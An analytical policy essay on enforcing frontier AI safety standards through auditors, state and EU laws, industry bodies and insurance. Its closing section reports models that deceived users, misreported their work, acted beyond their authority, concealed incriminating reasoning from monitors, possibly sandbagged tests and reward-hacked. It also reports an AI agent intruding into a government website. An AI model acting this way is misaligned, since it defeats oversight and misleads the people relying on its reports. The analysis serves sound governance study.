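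Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. Some weaker evidence supports paying auditors for accuracy. Reported pollution in the trial plants jumped when the bonuses began, although the researchers could not compare auditors with and without bonuses in the same year. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Auditors could take a higher fee and still invent the numbers if nobody checked. Checks would do little if plants could keep choosing lenient auditors, and random assignment would fail if the fee did not cover an honest audit. A regulator who copied only the cheapest change could not expect the same results. The trial lasted only two years, and the engineers might have started to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

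### Using the remedies on AI developers

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a federal law that would use several of these remedies. At first, only government examiners would examine developers. Accredited private verifiers could join later, one field of risk at a time, if an official certified that enough of them existed. In the second phase, the government and a verifier of the developer's choice would both examine the developer. In the third, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. Private verifiers would judge only whether the developer followed its framework. The government would always decide whether the framework was good enough, so a paid verifier would not make the judgement with the most room for leniency.

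Developers would pay fees into a regulator-run fund, which would pay the verifiers. A developer could not withhold payment after an unfavorable report, but it could still choose another verifier next time, so the fund would do little to make verifiers more independent. The plan also doesn't specify who would set the fee. If developers and verifiers negotiated the price and the fund only passed it on, a verifier could still win business by offering a cheap, superficial audit.

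Government assignment deals with the conflict more directly, because the developer cannot reward or punish an assessor it does not choose. ARI would also have the regulator investigate any marked difference between two examinations, and a verifier that had acted in bad faith could lose its accreditation, so it would be risky for the developer's chosen verifier to be much more lenient than the other. But the government would start assigning private verifiers only in the third phase, which ARI concedes may never arrive. Until then, the government's own examiners would have to provide the comparison.

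The plan also includes rotating both private verifiers and government teams. The Gujarat rules limited each audit firm to three years at a plant, but false reporting was still routine. An auditor who has to leave one client still benefits from a reputation for leniency when looking for the next. Rotation also has a drawback at a frontier developer, where a new assessor may need months to learn how the company trains and monitors its models. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. If the government chose the assessor, a term of several years would be less dangerous than under the present system because the developer could not decide whether to renew it.

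US law restricts which other services auditors and credit-rating agencies may sell to the firms they assess. ARI's plan has no such ban, but it would cap the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer. The cap would do little to restrain a large consulting firm. Under a 10 per cent cap, a non-profit with $20 million in income could accept up to $2 million from OpenAI, while a firm with $20 billion could accept $2 billion and would still have a very valuable client to protect. A ban on other business with the developer would solve this problem, and would probably prevent Accenture from assessing Anthropic.

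The remaining Gujarat remedies, repeat checks and pay for accuracy, are harder to apply to AI. The engineers who did the repeat checks in Gujarat used the same instruments and procedures as the auditors, so a large and consistent difference was good evidence of false reporting. With an AI model, two honest teams can get very different results if one is better at drawing out the model's abilities. A second team could reliably repeat simpler checks, such as whether the developer tested the version it released. For harder questions, the government could occasionally plant a fault in a model, give the model to assessors without telling them about the fault, and pay a bonus to those who found it. This would measure accuracy without anyone having to know every fault in a real model.

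### The shortage of independent assessors

In Gujarat, the new system attracted more auditors than it could assign to plants, and 42 audit firms were active in the first year. ARI writes that AI has no healthy market of independent verifiers, which is why its plan starts with the government. Random assignment would achieve little if only two or three organisations could do the work and one of them already advised the developer.

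Many of the available assessors also have ties to the developers. Beth Barnes of METR and Miles Brundage, for example, both used to work at OpenAI. Their experience probably makes them better assessors, but an assessor with such a past could also have friends at the company or want to return. The waiting period that Brundage and colleagues propose would therefore apply to moves in both directions between developers and auditors. They also want standard terms of engagement, so that a company cannot shop around for an auditor who will accept easier ones.

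Some assessors avoid the conflict over fees by refusing payment, as Transluce has done in its pilot with OpenAI. But Transluce still needs access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. METR and Redwood admitted to feeling a similar pressure when they wrote their Hugging Face report. Neither donations nor a pooled fund can solve this problem, which goes away only if the developer has to admit whoever the government sends.

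One advantage of a small market is that a developer has fewer assessors to shop among and each assessor has a valuable reputation to lose. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in concentrated markets have better incentives, but say recent American history shows that these incentives are not enough without oversight.

Higher fees could attract more assessors, but those fees would have to compete with the salaries and shares that developers offer. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation in tiers and by speciality, which would let a biologist qualify to judge one kind of test without being an expert in computer security. ARI proposes limiting verifiers' legal liability while the government examines the same field, then removing that protection once the public depends mainly on the verifiers' work. This would help new verifiers start but weaken one of their reasons to be careful, so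 the government's own examination would have to be thorough.

The remedies also differ in how many assessors they exclude. Bans on other business and long waiting periods would disqualify some of the few people who can do the job now. Government assignment, payment in advance and a register of commissioned assessments would disqualify nobody, so a regulator could introduce them immediately. It could then tighten the rules on personal and commercial ties as more assessors became available.

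## What makes an outside standard binding

An outside standard binds a developer when somebody can penalize the developer for falling short, and the developer cannot escape the penalty by leaving the scheme or rewriting the standard. A regulator can order remedies only if the law gives it the power, and few AI standards are backed by law. Besides governments, insurers, customers and the other members of an industry body can also impose penalties.

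| Source of force | Who can act | Against whom | Sanction | Position in frontier AI, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership rules | The industry body | Its members | Fines, suspension, expulsion | SAFA has not announced that it has opened |
| Contracts and procurement | A customer | Its supplier | Damages, cancellation, loss of future work | Depends on each contract |
| Insurance | The insurer | The policyholder | Higher premiums or no cover | No general duty to insure |
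| Statute | Usually an attorney general | Companies above a size threshold | Fines | In force in California; New York and Illinois follow in 2027 |
| Market access | A regulator | Anyone who wants to sell in its territory | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model | EU since August 2026; planned in Australia |
| Civil liability | People who suffer harm | Whoever is legally responsible | Compensation | Ordinary negligence law applies |

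The size of the sanction matters too. A company that cared only about money would comply if

p × (F + L) > C

where p is the chance that someone detects and proves a breach, F is the fine, L is anything else the company would lose, such as customers, and C is the cost of complying. Suppose a safeguard delays a release at a cost of $200 million, and the chance of proof is one in five. The fine and the other losses would have to total more than $1 billion. Companies have other reasons to behave well, but the formula helps in comparing one source of force with another. An auditor mainly raises p, for example, while a statute sets F.

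### Membership and contracts

Expulsion is a serious threat at FINRA because the law makes membership compulsory. A voluntary body such as SAFA would need to offer developers something they could not easily do without.

Customers could make an outside standard binding by writing it into their contracts. If a bank's contract requires its AI supplier to hold a certificate, the bank can cancel or sue when the certificate lapses. The US Department of Defense has done this with computer security. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, published 110 security requirements for contractors that handle sensitive information, and for years the contractors mostly assessed their own compliance. In November 2025 the department began to phase in a programme that requires many of them to hold a certificate from an accredited assessor to win a contract. A contractor that knowingly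 lies about its compliance can owe the government three times what the government lost.

A government could set similar conditions for the AI models it buys, often without a new law. But a contract mainly protects the buyer, just as the defence programme protects the Pentagon's own information, so it may do little for anyone else. A developer can also decline the contract, and a government that badly wants a model may waive its conditions.

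### Insurance and civil liability

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident has its own reason to check a company's safeguards. It can inspect before it sells a policy, charge more for poor practice, or refuse cover. It also gains from finding faults, unlike an auditor that hopes to be rehired.

Insurers are best at setting safety requirements for frequent, moderate losses, because they can learn from past claims which precautions matter. They have no claims from AI catastrophes to learn from. If a policy pays at most $100 million, a disaster that does $100 billion in damage costs the insurer no more than one that does $100 million, so the insurer has no financial reason to demand extra safeguards against the larger one. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers had asked regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from business policies.

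The demand for insurance depends largely on liability, since a company that nobody can sue needs little cover. Someone injured by an AI system can usually sue for negligence, and must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the harm. A developer that met a published standard has some evidence of care, while one that fell short will find it harder to call its conduct reasonable.

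*The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals case about tugboats, established that such evidence is not conclusive. Two tugs had lost the coal barges they were towing in a 1928 storm off New Jersey. They had no working radios, so they missed weather warnings that might have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still held the owners liable because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A frontier developer could likewise meet its industry's standard and still lose a case because the standard was too low.

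The threat of a lawsuit also stops growing once the damage exceeds what a company is worth, because the company cannot pay more than that. The claimant has to trace the harm to a particular model, which could be very difficult if an attacker had used several. Negligence law therefore puts more pressure on developers to prevent ordinary accidents than to prevent the catastrophes that company frameworks address.

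### Laws that hold a company to its own framework

California was the first American state to make the frameworks legally enforceable. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), signed that September, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn over $500 million a year. These companies must write, publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. If a company breaks its own framework, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, takes the same approach, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

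These laws give the state some of the power to check compliance and impose consequences, which companies used to hold alone. The company still writes the framework and can amend it. ARI points out that the state laws do not guarantee that a framework is adequate. An attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its commitments, but not because those commitments are too weak.

The laws also give developers a reason to write vague frameworks. A lapse like Anthropic's late tests in 2024 could now violate California law, but a prosecutor would struggle to prove a violation if the policy had promised only to test "regularly". A cautious lawyer will therefore advise a developer to remove from its framework the dates and numbers that an outside checker most needs.

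The laws also don't stop a company from withdrawing a promise, though it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Anthropic, for example, dropped its pledge to pause after California's law took effect.

The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. In the example of the $200 million safeguard, a $1 million fine would change almost nothing even if the state were certain to prove the breach. Deterrence would have to come from the other losses, such as the embarrassment of a trial and the disclosure of internal documents during it. A court might also count each release or each day as a separate violation, which would raise the total fine.

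### Illinois adds an annual audit

In July 2026, Illinois adopted the same basic law as California and New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its definitions and thresholds as closely following those of the other two states. The main addition is an outside audit, which neither of the other laws includes, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as part of a broader shift from documenting risk management to having someone else verify it.

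The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to hire an independent third-party auditor every year from 1 January 2028. The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Illinois does not license auditors or keep a list of approved ones, so the developer initially decides whether its choice qualifies.

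Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The Act does not define "financial interest". Accenture could probably audit Anthropic despite their joint business group if the term covers only shares and similar stakes, but not if it also covers a valuable commercial partnership. The Act also does not stop a developer from replacing an auditor whose report it disliked.

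The auditor must get all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. The auditor then reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations, and assesses whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have enough authority. A named lead auditor must sign the report, which must also disclose the method and any conflicts of interest.

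The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. It makes the redactions itself, for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and must explain their nature. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may redact it on the same grounds. The officials who decide whether to sue may therefore see less of the evidence than the developer does.

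A gap in the Act's whistleblower protections could also weaken the audits. The Act bars a developer from punishing its safety staff for reporting a serious danger or a violation to the state, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, but it doesn't cover reports to the outside auditor. An engineer who told the auditor about a skipped test might have to rely on other employment law for protection.

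The audit checks compliance with the Act, including whether the developer follows its own framework. A developer could pass with weak safety rules if it followed them perfectly, and the same is true of ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

Still, the audit makes the other penalties more credible. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a fine of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation. A signed audit report that lists material deviations helps the attorney general discover the breach and provides a good starting point for a lawsuit. Only the attorney general can sue under the Act, but private citizens keep their rights under other laws.

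Illinois also has a requirement that resembles a licence. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement and pay a fee to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists names, addresses and major owners, but filing it involves no safety test. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any fees owed.

A developer could eventually meet Illinois's requirements by following federal rules instead. The state can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as equivalent if it requires comparable incident reports and independent audits. A purely voluntary federal scheme would probably not qualify, because it would not require the reports or audits.

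### California's rules for verifiers

In September 2026 California, by contrast, regulated outside verifiers without requiring anyone to hire them. The state's SB 813, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to set up a system by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework".

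Companies, non-profits, universities and individuals can apply. The agency must consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough technical expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. Applicants must submit the tests and methods they plan to use. They may charge the developer market rates but, as in Illinois, may not accept a fee that depends on the result. The agency will write procedures for suspending an organisation that misrepresents its work, lacks independence or has poor security.

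Verification brings a modest legal benefit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit performed under a standard the agency has identified is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can present the audit as evidence of care, and the claimant can reply that the audit was superficial or that the company ignored it. The clause does not mention whether the developer passed, so a claimant could also use a bad result. The benefit is much weaker than the presumption of conformity in European law.

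LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* suggests that under an early draft, certification could have protected developers in civil cases, although bill trackers are not always reliable. A later draft would have created a state commission on AI standards, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), but neither provision survived. Strong protection would have attracted many more developers, but it would also have made a lenient verifier far more valuable to them. The weaker clause avoids most of that danger but gives developers less reason to take part.

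SB 813 could still give outside standards some legal weight in American courts. The agency has to consider existing texts from standard-setting organisations and convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. If it identified a specification from Appia or INCITS, a court would have to treat an audit against it as relevant, even though a private committee wrote the specification and no legislature voted on its contents.

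The companion law is stricter about who may work as an auditor. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state will open a public registry by 2029, and from then on nobody may offer or carry out a covered audit without registering. Auditors may not take on an audit if a business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general, and members of the public can report misconduct.

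An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from accepting a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting such a job during the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a developer can therefore write a favorable report and apply soon after the audit ends.

| Law | Who checks the developer | Is an outside check compulsory? | Main sanction |
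|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The attorney general | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | State authorities | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | Yes, every year from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | A verifier designated by the state | No | Loss of designation, for the verifier |
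| California AB 1405 | A registered auditor | No | Removal from the registry, for the auditor |

No law in the table lets an official or an auditor block the release of a dangerous model.

### Permission to sell in Europe and Australia

The European Commission can enforce the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it from the European market.

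Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. For the developer with $50 billion in revenue, the maximum is $1.5 billion, or about 11 days' revenue. If the chance of proving a violation is one in five, the expected fine would be $300 million, which is more than the $200 million cost of the safeguard. The same calculation for a first violation in California gives $200,000.

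These powers indirectly strengthen the voluntary code of practice, because a company that does not sign it has to show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other way. The Commission can also take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

Control over market access has its own limits. A developer can release a model elsewhere first, or never offer it in Europe, and a European recall does not remove it from American servers. The Commission also needs staff who can recognise a dangerous model. But few developers would want to give up a market of about 450 million people, so the threat of exclusion should affect how they behave even if it is rarely carried out.

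Australia has announced a similar plan. According to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), the government promised on 10 November to legislate for every frontier company that wants to operate in the country. Companies would have to maintain security throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents rapidly, publish a safety framework and respond to updated standards. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties" and receive technical help from the Australian AI Safety Institute.

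The last of the six duties, to respond when the standards change, could matter most for an outside standard because it would prevent a developer from keeping to the version it prefers. However, the government has not published a draft bill, a start date or a definition of a frontier company. It has also not decided what an independent evaluator would be allowed to see.

The plan followed an intrusion by an OpenAI agent into an Australian government health website. On the day of the announcement, the government released 18 recommendations from a review of the incident and called OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. One recommendation was to explore limits on how the state could use information that companies disclose about incidents and near misses. Such limits encourage early reports but reduce the state's power to punish. Aviation regulators in several countries accept similar limits because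 pilots who fear punishment may not report near misses.

Australia has less leverage than the EU because its market is much smaller. A developer might leave if Australia's rules were unusually costly. If the rules resembled the EU's, the developer could reuse most of the evidence it had prepared for the EU and would have little reason to leave.

### The White House Accord and the Paris call

The US federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

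Each company promised four layers of control. First, internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into systems. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work. Third, an independent auditor or evaluator assesses them from outside. Fourth, an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

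The Accord describes who should check, but leaves almost everything about the content of the standards to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The signatories will meet to "establish standards and best practices" themselves. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) adds only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

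On 3 December members of the administration's AI task force met the companies and set dates. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor, and the companies are to announce a process for controls that stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways (CNA, 2026). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by then.

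The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the minimum standards. During that month they can study how a company works, but they may have no agreed text to judge it against. The companies will write the minimum standards themselves, and even if those standards are weak, an auditor could truthfully report that every control was operating as intended.

The Accord sets no penalty for missing a date. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), relaying a Semafor report, calls the agreement nonbinding. A company that misses a date would mainly risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure. The FTC might also be able to act, since it has often treated a false promise in a company's privacy policy as deception. But it would need a promise specific enough to prove false, and the Accord contains few of these.

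The light terms did attract a broad group. Meta, which is not expected to join SAFA's first assessments, signed the Accord, and Mark Zuckerberg praised it. A stricter text might have lost his support. Whether six companies under a weak promise are safer than three under a strong one depends on what happens to the auditors' findings. Publishing them would give Congress a better basis for a law, but if the reports stay with the boards, outsiders will learn very little.

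The administration also has a less formal power. An executive order of 2 June led to a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models. In August ARI wrote that the administration was "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", and in September its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish the framework. If ARI is right, American developers do face a government check that can delay a release. But developers cannot prepare for criteria they have not seen, and the public has no way to check whether officials apply them equally to the president's friends and critics.

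Congress was considering several bills, and ARI's own plan shows what a binding federal rule might include. A regulator would set minimum standards for every framework, and no revision could expose the public to more danger than the previous version. Senior officials could halt development or release in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Private verifiers could report a breach, but only the government could impose a binding consequence. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

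The Paris call for AI safety and security, published in November, is a set of voluntary international commitments. BetaKit reports that its signatories include six governments (Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten AI companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. The companies agreed to some independent testing, early warnings, common technical standards and shutting systems down when things go wrong. The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, and it was unclear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

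Cohere signed even though its chief executive had accused the largest American developers of forming a cartel. Smaller companies may object less to common standards than to standards their rivals control. But signing commits Cohere to little while nobody can enforce the text, so its signature is weak evidence of what terms it would accept in a binding one.

### Responsible Care and the cost of having no sanctions

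The best-known test of whether such promises work is the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The industry's reputation suffered badly, and in 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association in the United States adopted the programme. Every member had to accept a set of principles and follow six codes of practice on subjects such as preventing pollution, running plants safely and transporting chemicals.

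Members reported their own progress to the association. In the early years, the association did not require independent checks, publish each company's results, or expel any member for breaking the codes. Supporters expected companies to comply anyway, because they would learn from one another and a manager who ignored the codes would lose the respect of colleagues elsewhere in the industry.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested this in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the federal Toxics Release Inventory, to which American plants report how much of each listed chemical they release. Their data covered about 3,600 plants belonging to some 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted the releases by toxicity and compared each plant's releases with what would be normal for its size and branch of the industry.

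Companies with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to belong to the programme. Although these companies had the most to improve, members improved more slowly than non-members, and King and Lenox found no evidence that joining had sped up their improvement. A company with high emissions could share in the programme's good reputation whether or not it improved. King and Lenox concluded that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions.

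The comparison is imperfect because companies chose whether to join, plants reported their own emissions, and the programme may have taught non-members some of the same practices. But later research with better methods reached an even less favourable result. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) followed more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and adjusted for the fact that companies chose whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme.

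The same two economists found a much better result for accidents in a companion study, which estimated that Responsible Care had cut industrial accidents at members' plants by well over half. The difference makes sense if companies follow a voluntary code when it serves their own interests. An explosion destroys the company's equipment, injures its workers and stops production, while most of the harm from legal air pollution falls on other people.

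If frontier developers behave the same way, voluntary standards should work fairly well against dangers that hurt the developer first, such as theft of its model or an agent that damages the developer's systems. They should work less well against dangers that fall mainly on strangers, such as a model that helps someone make biological weapons. A developer would suffer too if its model caused a massacre, but it might reasonably think this unlikely in any given year, while the commercial cost of a delay is certain.

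The association eventually reached a similar conclusion about its own programme. In the early 2000s, now called the American Chemistry Council, it began requiring members to get independent certification.

### INPO and the nuclear industry

American nuclear utilities opened the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, after a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant that March. Like Responsible Care, INPO was a private industry scheme that followed a disaster, but it differed in how closely it inspected members and in what could happen to those that did badly.

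INPO sends a team of about 20 people to each plant roughly every two years. Many are engineers on loan from other utilities, so they know how a control room ought to run. They watch the operators at work for around two weeks and give the plant a grade from 1, the best, to 5. INPO does not publish the grades. For many years it presented them at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, where the head of a badly run plant had to sit among colleagues who knew the result.

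Utilities faced financial pressure as well as embarrassment. They buy much of their property insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own together, which required members to belong to INPO and considered INPO's grades when setting premiums. Utilities could not go without this kind of insurance, because federal rules require a plant to carry at least $1.06 billion of it to pay for stabilising and cleaning up the site after an accident. A separate law makes every reactor's owner contribute to a common fund if damages from an accident at any plant exceed that plant's own liability cover, so one company's carelessness could cost the others money.

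The final source of pressure was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps its own inspectors at every plant and can order a reactor to shut down. A utility that ignored INPO's advice risked hearing the same criticism later from the commission.

In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the management of Pennsylvania's Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the company a scathing report blaming its senior management. INPO had understood the problem before the regulator acted, but the company's chairman and president left only after the shutdown, in early 1988.

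The industry's record improved in these years. Emergency shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than two by the early 1990s. INPO does not deserve all the credit, because the commission also wrote many new rules after Three Mile Island and utilities lost money whenever a reactor stopped. There was also no comparison group of reactors outside INPO, so the evidence is weaker than for Responsible Care.

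The combined system could also miss serious faults. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO's visits nor the commission's inspections had detected the damage.

Frontier developers share some of the nuclear industry's motives. An AI disaster at one company could lead to strict laws for all of them, so each has reason to worry about its rivals' safeguards. But nuclear utilities in the 1980s mostly served separate regions at prices that state officials approved, so they lost little by showing one another their methods. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, so an inspection team that included a rival's engineers would raise worries about trade secrets and, under the antitrust cases on boilers and plastic pipes, about fairness.

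Most of the American arrangements that INPO relied on are also missing for AI. SAFA or the Accord's auditors could grade developers, but no insurer has to be satisfied before a developer can operate, and no federal agency has published the criteria under which it could stop one. Congress could require frontier developers to hold a minimum amount of insurance, as utilities must. The insurers would then need technical assessments to set their premiums, and a developer could not escape a bad grade by resigning from SAFA. But private insurers might refuse to cover the largest losses. The nuclear industry had the same difficulty in 1957, and Congress responded by requiring a set amount of cover and capping the companies' liability above that. The cap made insurance possible, but it left the public to bear much of the cost of the worst accidents.

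## What accountability gains and loses when the standard moves

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, at some commercial cost, without any insurer, regulator or industry body requiring it to. This makes it a favourable case for letting companies govern themselves, since an outside body would have to improve on the company's own decision to withhold the model.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

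OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The Wall Street Journal had reported that day that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had or had not done, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe.

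Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that safety always involves a "trade-off" and that the model missed "the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting its work. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) adds that OpenAI had to balance the model's persistence in finishing tasks against its unauthorised behaviour. Although Jain explained the decision, OpenAI's leadership presumably made it, as the company's framework provides.

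The published accounts don't specify how strict the standard was. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations but does not name them. Jain's reasons did not refer to the capability thresholds in OpenAI's framework. When OpenAI released a cheaper related model, GPT-6.1 Terra, in October, it still rated that model under the framework's April 2025 version, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026). The public could not learn from that version of the framework what had stopped Astra.

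People knew much more about the model OpenAI had released three weeks earlier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which the model received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reported that the new model was harder to monitor, because it was less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning.

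A company can keep using a shelved model internally, and OpenAI released a successor to its shelved model seven weeks later. Both facts weaken the argument that a company owes the public less detail about a model nobody outside can use. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) covered the launch of the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. OpenAI wrote in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported its work.

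That is close to one of the faults for which OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 may still have been much better than GPT-6.1, but OpenAI compared it with GPT-6 Astra instead. Readers therefore cannot tell whether GPT-6.2 met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed or whether OpenAI lowered the standard.

### The same decision with an outside body

The outside body in this subsection is hypothetical, and so are its rules and numbers.

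Suppose an outside body had written the standard and OpenAI had kept every other power. The standard would need to limit how often a model may misreport its work. If GPT-6 Astra misreported its work in 2 per cent of test tasks and GPT-6.1 in 4 per cent, a common limit of 5 per cent would have allowed the release that OpenAI cancelled. A rule that no model may be worse than its predecessor would have stopped that release, but it would also let a rival release a model that misreported 15 per cent of its tasks if the rival's previous model had misreported 20 per cent. A shared standard would therefore need a fixed limit, and OpenAI's own standard might well have been stricter.

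Suppose instead that only the checking had moved outside OpenAI. An assessor who tested GPT-6.1 would probably have confirmed what OpenAI already admitted. The assessor would have been more useful in November, when it could have run the same tests on GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 and published both results. Even so, an assessor with a fixed set of tests would know less than OpenAI. According to *How we measure alignment*, OpenAI's release decisions also draw on what staff observe during training and internal use, and on AI agents that search for ways to make a model misbehave.

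Someone must also interpret conflicting results. OpenAI's own tests of GPT-6.2 Astra suggested slightly weaker performance on some biology tasks, while the outside firm Sequitur Research found large improvements. Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised some tests and held back. OpenAI decided how to interpret the disagreement, and it would still do so if an outside body only ran tests.

Moving the final decision to an outside body would have changed nothing in September, because a cautious body would have agreed with OpenAI. But in November, the body could have required a comparison with GPT-6.1 before allowing the new release. That launch came days before Anthropic's stock market debut, so a two-week delay would have pleased OpenAI's main rival, and the body would have needed to publish convincing reasons for it.

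| Power | What happened with GPT-6.1 Astra | Hypothetical: an outside body holds the power | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | OpenAI used an unpublished bar | A published limit on misreporting and on acting without permission | The limit is looser than OpenAI's bar |
| Interpreting | OpenAI judged that the results fell short | The body rules on unclear results and gives reasons | It understands the model less well |
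| Checking compliance | OpenAI ran the tests | An assessor tests the exact version due for release | It misses faults that appear only in daily use |
| Imposing consequences | OpenAI withheld the model | The body approves or blocks the release | OpenAI treats approval as the end of its own duty |
| Amending | OpenAI could change the bar unannounced | The body publishes each change in advance | An outdated test stays in force |

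### Public amendments and equal rules

If an outside body had governed the standard, OpenAI could not have changed the requirements between September and November without anybody noticing. Some changes are already visible without an outside standard, since Anthropic's February 2026 amendment was public and California now requires companies to publish material changes to their frameworks. Changes to working criteria that never appear in a framework can still go unnoticed, and an outside standard would help only if it covered those criteria too.

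OpenAI writes that a test environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so the body would also have to change the tests in its standard often. But the public would gain notice of each change and the reasons for it.

Rivals would also face the same rule, which would have made OpenAI's decision easier. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, relaying TechCrunch, gives results from the testing start-up Gray Swan for "reward hacking", in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. The rate was 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 50.9 per cent for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Of the three, only GPT-6.2 Astra would have met a 10 per cent limit without changes.

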